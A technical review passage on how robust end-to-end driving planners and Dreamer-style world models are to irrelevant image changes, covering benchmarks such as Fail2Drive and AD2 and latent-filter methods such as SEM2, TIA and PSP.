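Fog added 8 centimetres to the path error, and removing the image altogether added only 9. By this measure, the clean image improved the path very little, and fog removed most of that improvement, so the small increase under fog is weak evidence of robustness. With blank images, the planner had a smaller path error (0.46 metres) than a version of VAD that received camera images but whose planner didn't receive the speed directly (0.72 metres).

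VAD was using its cameras a little, although blanking the images hardly changed its path error. The share of plans that crossed the edge of the road rose from 2.47 to 3.71 per cent. The collision rate also rose, by nearly two-thirds, but this is weaker evidence because it involves fewer cases and amounts to only about a dozen more colliding plans. Li and colleagues therefore go too far in describing planning with blank images as largely unaffected.

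Any competent planner should plan a shorter path at half the speed, so VAD's reaction to the false speed reading is less serious than it appears. It is still worrying that VAD relied so completely on the reading when six working cameras showed the scene moving past at the real speed.

nuScenes makes this neglect easy to learn because most of its driving is straight ahead. Li and colleagues showed the effect with a simple planner of their own that received no speed reading. Training it to recognise the road map as well cut its collision rate on turns from 2.25 to 0.78 per cent, but raised it on straight roads from 0.40 to 0.91 per cent. Turns make up only 13 per cent of the test scenes, so the average got worse. When the team gave a similar planner the car's motion, its image features were strongest close to the car and often behind it, instead of on the road ahead.

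### Does the image matter more when the policy is driving?

In *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, He, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked the same question about a newer kind of planner. They ran open-loop and closed-loop tests on one model, the 3-billion-parameter version of Impromptu-VLA. It receives one front image and a text prompt that describes the car's motion over the past three seconds.

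The closed-loop test was NeuroNCAP, a photorealistic simulator that stages dangerous encounters, such as a stationary car in the lane. Its safety score runs from 0 to 5. The team ran each scenario 30 times and gave no credit for runs in which the car left the drivable area.

Some perturbations changed the image itself, and others changed the model's visual tokens, the vectors that represent small patches of the image. The table lists some of these perturbations.

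| Perturbation | Path error on nuScenes (m) | NeuroNCAP score | Collision rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.311 | 1.555 | 76.6 |
| Image replaced by random noise | 0.323 | 1.471 | 73.7 |
| Image removed | 0.333 | 1.328 | 79.3 |
| Image detail reduced by 90% | 0.319 | 1.066 | 85.0 |
| 90% of tokens dropped at random | 0.322 | 1.396 | 78.8 |
| Token positions shuffled | 0.317 | 1.310 | 81.4 |
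| Large blocks of tokens rearranged | 0.325 | 1.680 | 73.1 |

Without any image, the path error rose by only 7 per cent, but the NeuroNCAP score fell by 15 per cent. He and colleagues conclude that driving safely in a closed loop depends on vision much more than matching a recorded path does. In one of their examples, the model slowed for a stationary car when it had the image, but drove on along roughly the originally recorded path when it didn't.

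Overall, however, the model crashed in 77 per cent of scenarios with a perfect image and 79 per cent with no image. Even a perfect image barely helped it avoid crashes, so its small drop in performance isn't evidence of robustness.

Strangely, the model also scored worse with a very coarse image than with no image, and rearranging large blocks of the scene improved its score by 8 per cent. He and colleagues suggest that the scrambled scene made the model more cautious. The improvement could also be random variation, as they report no margins of error, and this would make the smaller drops in the table hard to interpret. Random variation is less likely to explain the large drop with a coarse image, which may mean that the model relies on a poor image when it would do better to use its other inputs.

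### The test a robust policy must pass

Suppose an image contains relevant content r, such as the lane and the car ahead, and irrelevant content u, such as clouds and billboards. A robust policy π has to meet two conditions, and a policy with no camera meets only the first:

- **Stable:** π(r, u′) ≈ π(r, u) when only the irrelevant content changes.
- **Responsive:** π(r′, u) ≈ a\*(r′) when the relevant content changes, where a\*(r′) is the right action for the new situation.

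VAD nearly met the first condition under fog, but its response to blank images suggests that it would often fail the second. A policy that brakes only for the dashboard light can fail both, because it can brake when the light comes on for no reason and drive on towards a pedestrian when the light stays off.

### Unfamiliar objects in Fail2Drive

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) comes closest to testing both conditions in closed-loop driving. Its benchmark has 100 pairs of short CARLA routes. The two routes in a pair share a location and traffic, but one adds something the planners didn't encounter in training. In some pairs the addition is a distractor, such as roadworks in another lane, a crowd on the pavement, or a picture of a child on a bus stop. In others it affects how the car should drive, as with an animal crossing the road or an unusual obstacle in the lane.

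The score is the harmonic mean of the driving score (DS) and the success rate (SR):

HM = 2 · DS · SR / (DS + SR)

HM drops to zero if a planner completes no route successfully, even if it drives part of the way safely. The table gives HM on the altered routes for the four strongest planners, with the relative change from the matching ordinary routes in brackets.

| Planner | Irrelevant objects | Slowing for unfamiliar things | Steering round unfamiliar obstacles | New behaviour needed |
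|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++ | 93.7 (−2%) | 77.0 (−8%) | 40.4 (−31%) | 47.2 (−44%) |
| SimLingo | 86.8 (−6%) | 71.1 (−9%) | 45.9 (−32%) | 31.2 (−64%) |
| HiP-AD | 82.3 (+4%) | 70.9 (−6%) | 40.8 (−27%) | 42.6 (−47%) |
| PlanT 2.0 | 82.9 (−14%) | 86.6 (−6%) | 36.2 (−44%) | 36.7 (−60%) |

Irrelevant objects lowered the score by an average of 4 per cent, while obstacles that the car had to steer round lowered it by 34 per cent. If these results hold on real roads, a filter that only removes distractions would address the smaller of the two problems.

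The 54 per cent average drop in the last column partly reflects the difficulty of handling any added hazard, familiar or not, because several of the ordinary routes are empty while the altered ones have a blocked road or people walking in the lane. The steering comparison is fairer because its ordinary routes contain a familiar obstacle that the car must also avoid.

Small changes to roadworks gave the clearest evidence of shortcuts. When Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the main warning sign, TransFuser++'s score fell from 33 to 0, although the rest of the obstruction remained. PlanT 2.0 depended on the traffic cones, and its score fell from 100 to 0 without them, even though the large warning sign remained. Each result comes from only a handful of routes, but a fall from 100 to 0 is hard to attribute to chance.

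The same dependence on cones explains some of PlanT 2.0's overreactions. It swerved around roadworks in a neighbouring lane, and around a mailbox on the centre line, positioned like a cone in CARLA's standard roadworks. PlanT 2.0 has no camera and receives the exact positions of objects from the simulator, so poor images can't have caused these errors and cleaning up the image wouldn't prevent them.

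SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 also drove about 10 per cent slower when irrelevant objects were present. Gerstenecker and colleagues treat this as a fault, but some of the slowing may be good driving. A careful driver might well slow down beside a crowd on the pavement, so not every object on their list is clearly irrelevant.

Other tests put a wall across the road. In four of five cases the wall carried a full-size photograph of a road, and in the fifth it was plain brick. All four planners scored zero. SimLingo adjusted its path to follow the road in the photograph. TransFuser++ failed to react even though it also has LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses. More sensors don't help if the planner has never learned to stop for a solid object in its path.

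The planners did much better when an unfamiliar object resembled a familiar one. TransFuser++ and HiP-AD were more likely to react correctly to deer and zebras, which have long, visible legs, than to pigs and crocodiles. Three of the four planners handled snow or stickers on stop signs well. SimLingo's stop-sign violations rose from 6 to 33 per cent of the scenarios. It generally still recognised the sign but stopped too far from the line.

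One general defence is to add a separate system that checks whether the road is physically clear. In *ROSE-Drive*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) add object tracking, free-space measurement and separate skills for passing obstacles to a frozen driving model. On the Longest6 benchmark, which they kept out of development, this raised SimLingo's driving score from 22 to 47. The added system also handles traffic rules and merging, so the gain can't be credited to obstacle checks alone.

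### Natural distractors and worst-case ones

A crowd on the pavement isn't there to fool the car. An attacker, by contrast, can look for the change that does the most harm. With L as the harm done by irrelevant content u, the two risks are:

natural risk = average of L(u) over the conditions a car meets

worst-case risk = maximum of L(u) over the changes an attacker could make

A policy can have a low natural risk and a high worst-case risk if its failures are rare but easy to find. Good results with billboards and crowds are therefore weak evidence that a policy would withstand an attacker. Researchers also can't learn much from a successful attack about how often a car would fail in ordinary traffic.

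*AD2* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tested three kinds of attack on camera images in CARLA: blur that sound can cause in a stabilised camera, coloured stripes from electromagnetic interference, and faint patterns designed to make object detectors report objects that aren't there. The attacks targeted two planners, Transfuser and Interfuser, and left the LiDAR and other sensors undisturbed. The attacker could not see inside the planners or query them, so these results are not the worst case.

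The table gives driving scores when the interference affected every frame, every fourth frame, or every eleventh frame (about twice a second). The scores for stripes and ghost objects are from the strongest setting.

| Planner and interference | None | Every frame | Every fourth | Every eleventh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfuser, blur | 100 | 0.1 | 18 | 36 |
| Transfuser, stripes | 100 | 0.3 | 100 | 21.6 |
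| Transfuser, ghost objects | 100 | 5.4 | 21.6 | 60 |
| Interfuser, blur | 74.2 | 1.5 | 26.1 | 70 |
| Interfuser, stripes | 74.2 | 60 | 12.6 | 100 |
| Interfuser, ghost objects | 74.2 | 50 | 35 | 42 |

Both planners failed badly under constant blur. Transfuser had 11 collisions and ran three red lights, and Interfuser got stuck after 9 per cent of the route. These failures are too large to be an artefact of the scoring.

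The other results are much less certain, because every test used the same 1.1-kilometre route and the paper gives a single result per setting. One collision with a vehicle cuts a perfect score to 60. Transfuser scored 100 with stripes in every fourth frame but 21.6 with stripes in every eleventh, and Interfuser did better with some stripes than with none. Sahu and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on whether the interference happens to cover something important, but chance differences in traffic could produce the same pattern.

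Interfuser's smaller losses have been attributed to its safety controller, which limits the planner's actions. This is plausible, but the same limits made Interfuser drive so slowly with clean images that it ran out of time after 74 per cent of the route.

The proposed defence is a small network that checks for inconsistencies between overlapping cameras and between consecutive frames. When it detects interference, the car could switch to a simpler backup and stop safely, although the team didn't test that step. The detector correctly classified all 4,450 test examples, which came from a route that wasn't in its training data. But the training data included the same three kinds of interference as the test, and the team didn't test the detector against an attacker who knows how it works.

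Detection was much harder without examples of interference to train on. A method that flags unusual images detected the blur but largely failed to distinguish images with stripes or ghost objects from clean ones. A perturbation can therefore disrupt the driving without triggering a general-purpose detector.

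## How is a latent filter supposed to reduce sensitivity?

A latent filter is supposed to give the policy a summary of the scene that stays the same when irrelevant parts of the image change. If that summary leaves out the brightness of the sky, a brighter sky can't alter the steering. This works only if the filter still separates relevant from irrelevant information in conditions it wasn't trained on, which is the weakest assumption in the argument.

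A latent filter acts on the numbers that the encoder produces. It differs from an image filter, which cleans or masks the pixels before they reach the encoder, and from a safety filter, which overrides dangerous actions after the policy has chosen them. Zelezetsky and colleagues list several image filters, including SAM-G, which uses a pretrained segmentation model to pick out task-relevant objects. Interfuser's safety controller is an example of a safety filter.

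### The latent state of a Dreamer-type agent

Much of the work on latent filters builds on Dreamer, a family of reinforcement learning agents. A Dreamer agent learns a world model, then trains its policy on sequences that the world model predicts. The world model is usually a recurrent state-space model (RSSM), a design from Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*. Its latent state has two parts, a deterministic memory h and a stochastic state z, which the model draws from a probability distribution. With x for the image and a for the action, each step works as follows:

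- **Memory:** hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)
- **Prior:** p(zₜ | hₜ), a prediction of z from memory alone
- **Posterior:** q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ), an estimate of z that also uses the new image

Suppose a cyclist passes behind a parked lorry. The memory can still hold the cyclist's position and speed, and the prior gives the places where the cyclist might now be. When the cyclist reappears, the posterior narrows these down to one.

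Hafner and colleagues found that the RSSM's deterministic and stochastic parts were both crucial for planning. A purely deterministic model can't represent several possible futures, and a purely stochastic one has trouble remembering anything for long. They compare the RSSM to a non-linear Kalman filter, which combines a prediction with each new measurement. "Filtering" in that sense means estimating the current state from past observations, not removing irrelevant information.

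The best-known version is DreamerV3, from Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*. Training minimises a sum of three terms:

loss = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1·L_rep

L_pred = −ln p(x | h, z) − ln p(r | h, z) − ln p(c | h, z)

L_dyn = max(1, KL[sg(q) ‖ p])

L_rep = max(1, KL[q ‖ sg(p)])

The first term measures how well h and z together predict the image x, the reward r and whether the episode continues, c. Predicting x, the image the model has just received, is called reconstruction. The other two terms use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the posterior q is from the prior p and is zero if they match. Training holds the distribution marked "sg" fixed, so L_dyn improves the prediction and L_rep makes the encoder's output easier to predict. Neither term affects training once the divergence is below 1 nat (about 1.44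 bits).

The policy takes h and z as input, not the image. A perturbed image therefore affects the action through z. At the next step z enters the memory, so one corrupted frame can still influence the steering after the camera images return to normal.

### Why the model stores clouds

The reconstruction term counts every pixel equally. In the simplest version, which assumes Gaussian errors of fixed size, it amounts to the squared difference between the real and reconstructed images. In an invented 64 × 64 grey image with pixel values from 0 to 1, the sky fills a third of the image (1,365 pixels) and a distant car fills 36 pixels. Leaving out clouds that differ from plain sky by 0.1 adds 1,365 × 0.1², or about 13.7, to the squared error. Leaving out a car that differs from the road by 0.5 adds 36 × 0.5², or 9. A model with room for only one gets a lower loss by storing the clouds.

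The KL terms limit what the model stores by penalising unpredictable information, whether or not it is relevant. If eight cloud patterns are equally likely given the memory and the image shows which one is present, the divergence is ln 8, or about 2.1 nats. From the next frame on, the pattern can be predicted from memory, so keeping it adds almost nothing to the KL terms while it continues to improve every reconstruction. The same is true of a building that stays in view. Pixel noise changes completely in every frame, so storing it would add as much to the KL terms each time.

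*Policy-shaped prediction* (Hutson, Kauvar and Haber, 2024) tested this with a simulated running cheetah. The background was a detailed grid of colours that depended only on the agent's last action and the elapsed time, so DreamerV3's model could learn to predict it. The agent's return was 158, compared with 521 on the normal background. The model reproduced the grid accurately but blurred or omitted the cheetah. When the same grids appeared in random order, the agent learned to run.

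In *Learning Task Informed Abstractions*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2021) found a similar effect with the original Dreamer. On a plain background, halving or doubling the size of the world model made little difference. On a complex background, models of every size did much worse, but larger ones did better than smaller ones, which suggests that the background was using up the model's capacity.

Removing the image decoder to reduce sensitivity can also reduce performance. Stopping the reconstruction loss from shaping the latent state hurt DreamerV3's performance much more than stopping the reward and value losses from doing so, because the agent had learned most of its representation of its surroundings by reconstructing images.

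These experiments show that irrelevant detail can interfere with learning. They are weaker evidence about sensitivity, because the agents were trained with the distracting backgrounds. A latent filter could help an agent learn faster among distractions without making the trained policy less sensitive to changes it had not seen in training.

### The argument for filtering

Gao, Mu and colleagues (2022), in *Enhance Sample Efficiency and Robustness of End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving*, make the case for driving. They argue that world models store clouds, rain and buildings, and that a rainstorm may therefore change the latent state and directly alter the car's action. The full argument has four premises:

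1. The latent state mixes information that matters for driving with information that doesn't.
2. The policy's actions depend partly on the irrelevant information.
3. A learned filter can separate the two kinds of information.
4. The separation still holds under perturbations that were absent from training.

If all four are true, a policy that reads only the filtered state should be less sensitive to irrelevant changes.

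The first premise is well supported for models that reconstruct images, but the second is true of only some policies. A policy can ignore clouds even when its latent state contains a lot of information about them, and most of the strong planners in *Fail2Drive* lost little performance when irrelevant objects appeared.

The third premise holds only if each piece of information is either relevant or irrelevant, but rain can be both, since it changes how the car should drive as well as how the image looks. A filter that removes all trace of the weather would make the policy steadier, but also more dangerous, because the car could no longer adjust its driving to the rain.

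The fourth premise is the weakest. A learned filter is a neural network, usually trained on the same images as the policy, and it can fail on unfamiliar images for the same reasons. In Gao and colleagues' SEM2, the filter takes h and z as input. A storm that shifts h and z therefore shifts the filter's input, and nothing guarantees that its output will stay the same.

### An illustration with lane offset and brightness

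In this invented example, the latent state has just two numbers. The first, z₁, is the car's offset from the lane centre in metres. The second, z₂, is the brightness of the image, which is always 1 in training. The policy steers according to this readout:

estimated offset = z₁ + w(z₂ − 1)

In training, z₂ − 1 is always zero, so the readout is exactly right for every value of w, and training does not favour w = 0 over w = 0.2. If the brightness rises to 3, a policy with w = 0.2 makes an error of 0.2 × (3 − 1) = 0.4 metres. It would steer a car in the middle of its lane as if the car were 40 centimetres to one side.

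A perfect filter would remove z₂, which is the same as setting w to 0. But if the filter is trained only at brightness 1, every w fits its training data, as with the policy. Something other than the data must then push w to 0, such as a penalty on unnecessary weights or a design that keeps brightness out.

Varying the brightness in training solves the problem. If z₁ is accurate, the average squared error is w² times the average of (z₂ − 1)², which is zero only when w = 0. Varying the brightness works with or without a filter, so an experiment that adds both a filter and more varied images can't show which of them helped.

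Neither remedy works if the perturbation has altered z₁. Suppose random pixel noise makes the encoder output an offset of 0.3 metres when the car is in the centre. The brightness contains no information about this error, so no value of w removes it. *CF-JEPA* (2026) describes a world model that splits the latent state into parts the agent can and can't control, and acknowledges a similar limit. The split handles extra background pixels or noise well, but not something that hides the task itself.

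Removing brightness can even do harm. If each extra unit of brightness pushes z₁ up by 0.1 metres, then w = −0.1 corrects the error exactly. A filter that discards z₂ also removes this correction, which leaves an error of 0.2 metres at brightness 3.

Real encoders may behave more like the last two cases than the first, because the drift that Zelezetsky and colleagues measured was mostly along directions already in use, rather than along a spare direction like z₂ that a filter could delete.

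### Filters trained on labels, rewards or dynamics

The most direct training signal is a label that specifies what matters. SEM2, for example, trains its filter to draw a bird's-eye map of the road, the route and nearby vehicles, using correct maps from the simulator as labels. These are privileged labels, which a real car doesn't have while driving. They let an engineer decide what counts as relevant, but training on them doesn't reward the filter for keeping anything missing from the map, such as a fallen tree. They also don't determine w. If every labelled image has the same brightness, a filter with w = 0.2 matches the labels perfectly.

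Other filters learn from rewards and dynamics, keeping whatever helps predict the next reward and latent state. Bisimulation, for example, treats two situations as the same if they bring the same rewards and lead to equivalent situations. This requires no labels, but Fu and colleagues argue that reward alone captures too little. A simulated humanoid's centre of mass is enough to predict its reward for moving forward, but choosing its next action may require the position of every limb. In driving, a collision penalty arrives only at the crash, so the next reward carries little information about a car 50 metres ahead.

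Predicting the next latent state can have the opposite fault, which is that the state keeps clouds and buildings because they are easy to predict. *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (2024) similarly criticizes DreamerPro, an agent that learns its latent state without reconstructing images, for not letting the reward influence what that state contains. In tests by Hutson and colleagues, DreamerPro's return on the cheetah task was 908 with the normal background but only 40 with the predictable grid, so leaving out the image decoder was not enough to make it ignore the background.

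### The information bottleneck

An information bottleneck limits how much the policy can know. Pacelli and Majumdar (2020), in *Learning Task-Driven Control Policies via Information Bottlenecks*, trained a network to turn each observation into a few task-relevant variables, s̃, and a policy that acts on these alone. With s for the true state of the robot and its surroundings, training minimises:

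J = β·E[total cost] + Σₜ I(sₜ; s̃ₜ)

The cost measures how badly the robot does its task. The mutual information I measures how much information s̃ contains about s, and is zero if it contains none. A larger β puts more weight on doing the task well. The team tried several values of β and chose the policy with the least estimated information among those that kept the cost below a set limit.

They compared this method with ordinary reinforcement learning on three simulated tasks. In the first, a robot has to stop at a target between a wall and a lava pit. In the second, it has to use camera images to get under a ball by the time the ball lands. In the third, a robot arm lifts a mug using a depth camera, which measures distance. Lower scores are better on all three tasks.

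| Task and condition | Ordinary policy | Bottleneck policy |
|---|---|---|
| Lava, training conditions (cost) | 31.0 | 36.2 |
| Lava, strongest sensor noise (cost) | 172.4 | 37.4 |
| Ball, training conditions (metres from ball) | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Ball, pixel noise σ = 0.10 (metres) | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Ball, pixel noise σ = 0.25 (metres) | 1.87 | 0.27 |
| Mug, training conditions (failed grasps) | 10.7% | 9.4% |
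| Mug, turned to any angle (failed grasps) | 18.2% | 13.2% |
| Mug, wider range of positions (failed grasps) | 36.7% | 35.8% |

The mug results fit the theory best. The bottleneck made the arm less sensitive to new mug angles, which hardly matter for lifting a nearly round mug. It made almost no difference with new mug positions, which do matter. A filter can't help a policy deal with relevant changes that were missing from its training.

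In the lava task, the bottleneck policy became robust by largely ignoring its sensor. From any starting point, the robot drove into the wall, then moved a fixed distance to the target. This is a clever use of the wall, but a car on a public road can't do anything similar. The policy is stable but unresponsive, and it succeeds only because this task requires so little response to its sensor.

The ball-catching task is closer to driving with a noisy camera. The bottleneck doubled the error on clean images and didn't help until the noise exceeded σ = 0.10, about the strength *GWMDriveVLA* uses. Under the strongest noise, however, the bottleneck policy missed by 27 centimetres, compared with almost two metres for the ordinary policy.

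The team also replaced the red brick wall behind the ball with seven other backgrounds. The bottleneck policy had a lower cost on six of them, and the exception was a background of a similar red. On two of the six, its cost still corresponded to missing the ball by more than a metre.

The improvement on new backgrounds is somewhat surprising, because the penalty didn't measure information about the background. The true state s in this task contained only the positions and speeds of the robot and ball. One possible reason for the improvement is that a policy that uses less of its input reacts less to any change in it. The method needs the true state during training, so it depends on privileged labels, as SEM2 does.

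Pacelli and Majumdar give an upper bound on the cost in a changed environment, and this bound is lower when the mutual information is lower. But it covers only changes up to a size that also depends on the mutual information. Reducing the information tightens the bound but shrinks the range of changes it covers, so the experiments are better evidence than the bound.

### Separating the latent state into parts

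Separation methods give the world model somewhere else to put irrelevant information. The model can still reconstruct the whole image, but the policy reads only part of the latent state. Wang, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Denoised MDPs*, sort information by whether the agent can influence it and whether it affects the reward. In driving, the four kinds might look like this:

| | Affects the reward | Doesn't affect the reward |
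|---|---|---|
| **The car can influence it** | Position in the lane | The car's own shadow |
| **The car can't influence it** | Traffic lights | Clouds |

Task Informed Abstractions (TIA), the method of Fu and colleagues, separates information by reward. It trains two RSSMs side by side. The task model has to predict the reward, while training penalises the distractor model if its latent state allows the reward to be predicted. Each produces an image, and a learned mask M, with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, combines them:

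reconstruction = M × task image + (1 − M) × distractor image

The distractor model also has to reconstruct the entire image by itself. Without this requirement, it could store nothing while the task model did all the reconstruction. The policy takes only the task model's state as input.

The mask works best when the distraction occupies its own area of the image. Wang and colleagues found that TIA could not ignore camera shake, which shifts the robot and the background together. This matters for driving because the car's motion changes nearly every pixel in every camera frame.

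A Denoised MDP divides the latent state according to what affects what. In the fuller version, x responds to the agent's actions and affects the reward, y changes by itself, and z may respond to everything but affects neither the reward nor the other parts. The loss makes it more expensive to store information in x:

loss = reconstruction and reward terms + (1 + c)·KL_x + KL_y + KL_z

With c above zero, training moves information out of x whenever another part can hold it. The policy reads only x.

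This discards y even though y can affect the reward. Wang and colleagues show that this is safe if y only adds to or subtracts from the reward and never influences x. A traffic light doesn't meet this condition, because the penalty for crossing on red depends on both the light and the car's movement. A correctly fitted model would therefore keep the light in x, even though the car can't influence it. *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* nonetheless criticises the method for tending to overlook uncontrollable factors that may affect the reward.

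*Iso-Dream* (Pan, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) separates what the agent controls from what it doesn't, but doesn't always discard the uncontrollable part. One branch of the model takes the agent's actions as input, a second changes without them, and a third holds the static background. To keep the first branch focused on what the agent controls, a small network learns to predict the action from two successive states of that branch. For driving, the model predicts how the uncontrollable branch, which mainly represents other vehicles, will change over the next few steps, and the policy uses these predictions. For a simulated robot with a video playing in the background, the policy doesn't use this branch.

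The designer makes that choice for each environment, so Iso-Dream doesn't learn whether uncontrollable things matter. In the robot tasks, it had higher returns than DreamerV2, with 911 against 655 for walking and 659 against 475 for the cheetah. But training and testing used the same kind of video background, so the results don't test the fourth premise.

*CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method and a more direct test. It re-encodes the latent state of a large pretrained world model into four groups that match the four kinds of information above. Only the two controllable groups receive the action, and a reward predictor uses only the two groups meant to affect the reward. On a scale where random actions score 0 and an expert scores 1, planning with the new model raised the average score from 0.175 to 0.199 on ten familiar tasks. On six altered versions absent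 from the training data, the average rose from 0.246 to 0.307. In four new environments, neither model did meaningfully better than random actions.

When only the background changed, most of the resulting change was outside the two reward-relevant groups, which is some support for the fourth premise. The planning scores are weaker support because only two of the six altered tasks had a new background, while the others had a new object or maze. The planner also doesn't discard any groups, since the reward predictor it uses can use all four.

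### Using the policy's own gradients

Policy-Shaped Prediction (PSP), the method of Hutson and colleagues, uses the policy itself to decide which pixels matter. It computes the gradient of the action with respect to each pixel, which measures how much the action would change if that pixel changed slightly. These gradients are noisy, so a pretrained segmentation model divides the image into objects, and PSP averages the size of the gradients within each one. The average becomes a weight Wᵢ in the reconstruction loss:

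image loss = Σᵢ Wᵢ (x̂ᵢ − xᵢ)²

Here xᵢ is the real value of a pixel and x̂ᵢ is its reconstructed value. An error in an object that strongly affects the action adds more to the loss than the same error in the sky. PSP mixes these weights with uniform weights in a ratio of nine to one, so the model still learns a little about everything else. Without the uniform weights, a bad policy early in training could give the wrong objects high weights and never receive the information it needed to improve.

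A second component discourages the encoder from storing the agent's previous action, which the world model already receives directly. Both components operate only during training. The trained agent runs exactly like DreamerV3 and reads the whole latent state, so the filtering comes entirely from what the model has learned to store.

The table gives average returns on the cheetah task over three training runs. DrQ-v2 is an agent without a world model.

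| Background | DreamerV3 | TIA | Denoised MDP | PSP | DrQ-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 521 | 774 | 763 | 712 | 736 |
| Unrelated video | 244 | 549 | 397 | 409 | 364 |
| Grid set by action and time | 158 | 200 | 7 | 383 | 565 |

PSP did best of the world-model agents on the grid, but DrQ-v2, which has no filter, did better. DrQ-v2 trains its encoder directly to choose good actions, so it has no reconstruction loss that rewards storing the background. This suggests that some of the sensitivity that latent filters reduce is caused by reconstruction.

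The grid was also an unfair test for the Denoised MDP. Hutson and colleagues used the simpler version, which removes only what the agent can't influence, and the grid depended on the agent's actions. The fuller version has a separate component for such information, but they didn't test it.

It is uncertain which part of PSP helped. Gradient weighting alone raised DreamerV3's return on the grid from 158 to 379, almost as high as with the full method. Discouraging the encoder from storing the action, without any weighting, raised it to 324. But using both without the segmentation model gave only 188. Each version was run three times, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

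Gradients also reflect whatever the policy uses, including things it should ignore. If a policy brakes because of a dashboard light, PSP will train the world model to store the light accurately. With the normal cheetah background, which never changed, gradient weighting alone lowered the return from 521 to 418. Hutson and colleagues suggest that the policy had never needed to become robust to background changes, so its gradients with respect to the background may have been large. The same problem can arise in the brightness example. The gradient of the readout with respect to z₂ is w, so brightness would count as important if the policy happened to learn w = 0.2.

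## Does a filter trained on a semantic map make driving more robust?

It may, but the evidence is limited. In the main direct test, SEM2, a simulated driving agent with such a filter, kept its full return in bad weather with a noisy camera, while a similar agent without the filter lost 13 to 16 per cent of its return. The test used only three training runs per agent, one noise level and clean lidar data, and nobody seems to have repeated it. The map used in training also determines what counts as relevant. SEM2's map leaves out traffic lights, for example, so its training does little to make the filter keep them.

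### How SEM2 works

Gao and colleagues built SEM2 on DreamerV2, the predecessor of DreamerV3. Ten times a second, the agent receives a front-camera image and a lidar scan drawn as a second image. It encodes both into the memory h and stochastic state z of a recurrent state-space model. A small network, the semantic filter S, then turns these into another state, sᵐ:

sᵐ ~ S(sᵐ | h, z)

The model must use only sᵐ to predict the reward and to draw a bird's-eye map of the road, the planned route, nearby vehicles and the car itself. The policy also reads only sᵐ. The model reconstructs the camera and lidar images from the unfiltered h and z, so it can store a cloud in h and z without passing it to the policy.

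Training minimises a sum of four terms:

loss = −ln p(x | h, z) − ln p(m | sᵐ) − ln p(r | sᵐ) + KL[q(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h)]

- The first term measures the error in reconstructing the camera and lidar images, x, from the unfiltered state.
- The second measures the error in drawing the map from the filtered state. The simulator supplies the correct map, m.
- The third measures the error in predicting the reward, r, from the filtered state.
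- The KL term, as in other Dreamer agents, keeps the estimate of z close to what the model predicted from memory.

(The published formula presents this sum as a lower bound to maximise, but the signs are those of a loss to minimise. The published training procedure also has the filtered state predict the car's own motion, which the formula omits.)

The loss trains the filter to keep the information needed for the map and the reward, but no term penalises it for letting other information through. The KL term does not do this because it acts on z before the filter. Gao and colleagues also made the filtered state the same size as the unfiltered one, with 2,048 continuous numbers and 32 categorical variables with 32 options each. SEM2 is therefore not an information bottleneck like Pacelli and Majumdar's.

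This matters because Gao and colleagues trained SEM2 in only one kind of weather, so, as in the brightness example, training on its labels couldn't make it ignore brightness. The optimiser, AdamW, pulls weights slightly towards zero, which could make SEM2 more likely to ignore brightness, but the paper doesn't report how strong that pull was.

SEM2 also changes the mix of training data. Most driving is along straight, quiet roads, so SEM2 separately stores the last 6.4 seconds of every drive that ended in a collision or a lane departure. A sampler replays these moments more often as the agent improves, until they make up as much as half of the training data. The sampler is unrelated to filtering, so the version of SEM2 without it is the right one to compare with DreamerV2.

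### The test in rain and noise

Gao and colleagues trained each agent in CARLA's Town 3 at noon in clear weather, among 100 other vehicles, for 300,000 steps, or a little over eight hours of driving. They tested the agents in hard rain at noon and in a wet sunset, with salt-and-pepper noise on the camera images at p = 0.1. SEM2's images measure 128 × 128 pixels, so the noise turned about 1,640 of the 16,384 pixels black or white in every frame.

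The table gives the average return, the reported spread and the change from clear noon. SAC is a reinforcement learning agent without a world model.

| Agent | Clear noon, no noise | Hard rain, noise | Wet sunset, noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 534.9 ± 122.3 | 436.8 ± 95.1 (−18.3%) | 461.1 ± 105.5 (−13.8%) |
| DreamerV2 | 1655.9 ± 314.8 | 1435.1 ± 255.0 (−13.3%) | 1390.4 ± 338.6 (−16.0%) |
| SEM2 without the sampler | 2017.1 ± 127.1 | 2081.1 ± 176.4 (+3.2%) | 2098.2 ± 163.5 (+4.0%) |
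| Full SEM2 | 2719.1 ± 158.4 | 2757.6 ± 156.0 (+1.4%) | 2775.9 ± 120.2 (+2.1%) |

The published percentages for SEM2 without the sampler are 3.9 and 4.9, but calculating them from the returns gives 3.2 and 4.0. The error is small and doesn't affect the conclusion that the filter accounts for the robustness and the sampler has little effect on it.

The comparison's one real strength is that both agents had the same labels. The DreamerV2 baseline also learned to draw the map, but from its unfiltered state, so the main difference between the agents was the policy's input.

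Gao and colleagues tested the role of the labels separately. Adding map prediction to DreamerV2 without a filter hardly changed its return during training, whereas adding the filter clearly raised it. This is evidence that the filter helps learning, but the experiment didn't include bad weather or noise. The filter also adds two layers of 1,024 units between the latent state and the policy. The team didn't train a version with those layers but without map prediction, which would have shown whether the added capacity helped.

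The filter did improve ordinary driving. In drives of up to 50 seconds on random roads, it raised the success rate from 51.0 to 64.7 per cent, mainly by cutting lane departures from 19.3 to 8.0 per cent. Collisions fell only from 29.0 to 26.3 per cent. Adding the sampler raised success to 79.7 per cent and cut collisions to 14.3 per cent.

### Is the difference in robustness real?

DreamerV2's return fell by 221 points in hard rain and 266 at wet sunset, both less than its spread of 315 points at clear noon. If the spreads are standard deviations over three independent runs, each fall is about one standard error, so chance could easily produce it. SEM2's small gains are even harder to distinguish from no change.

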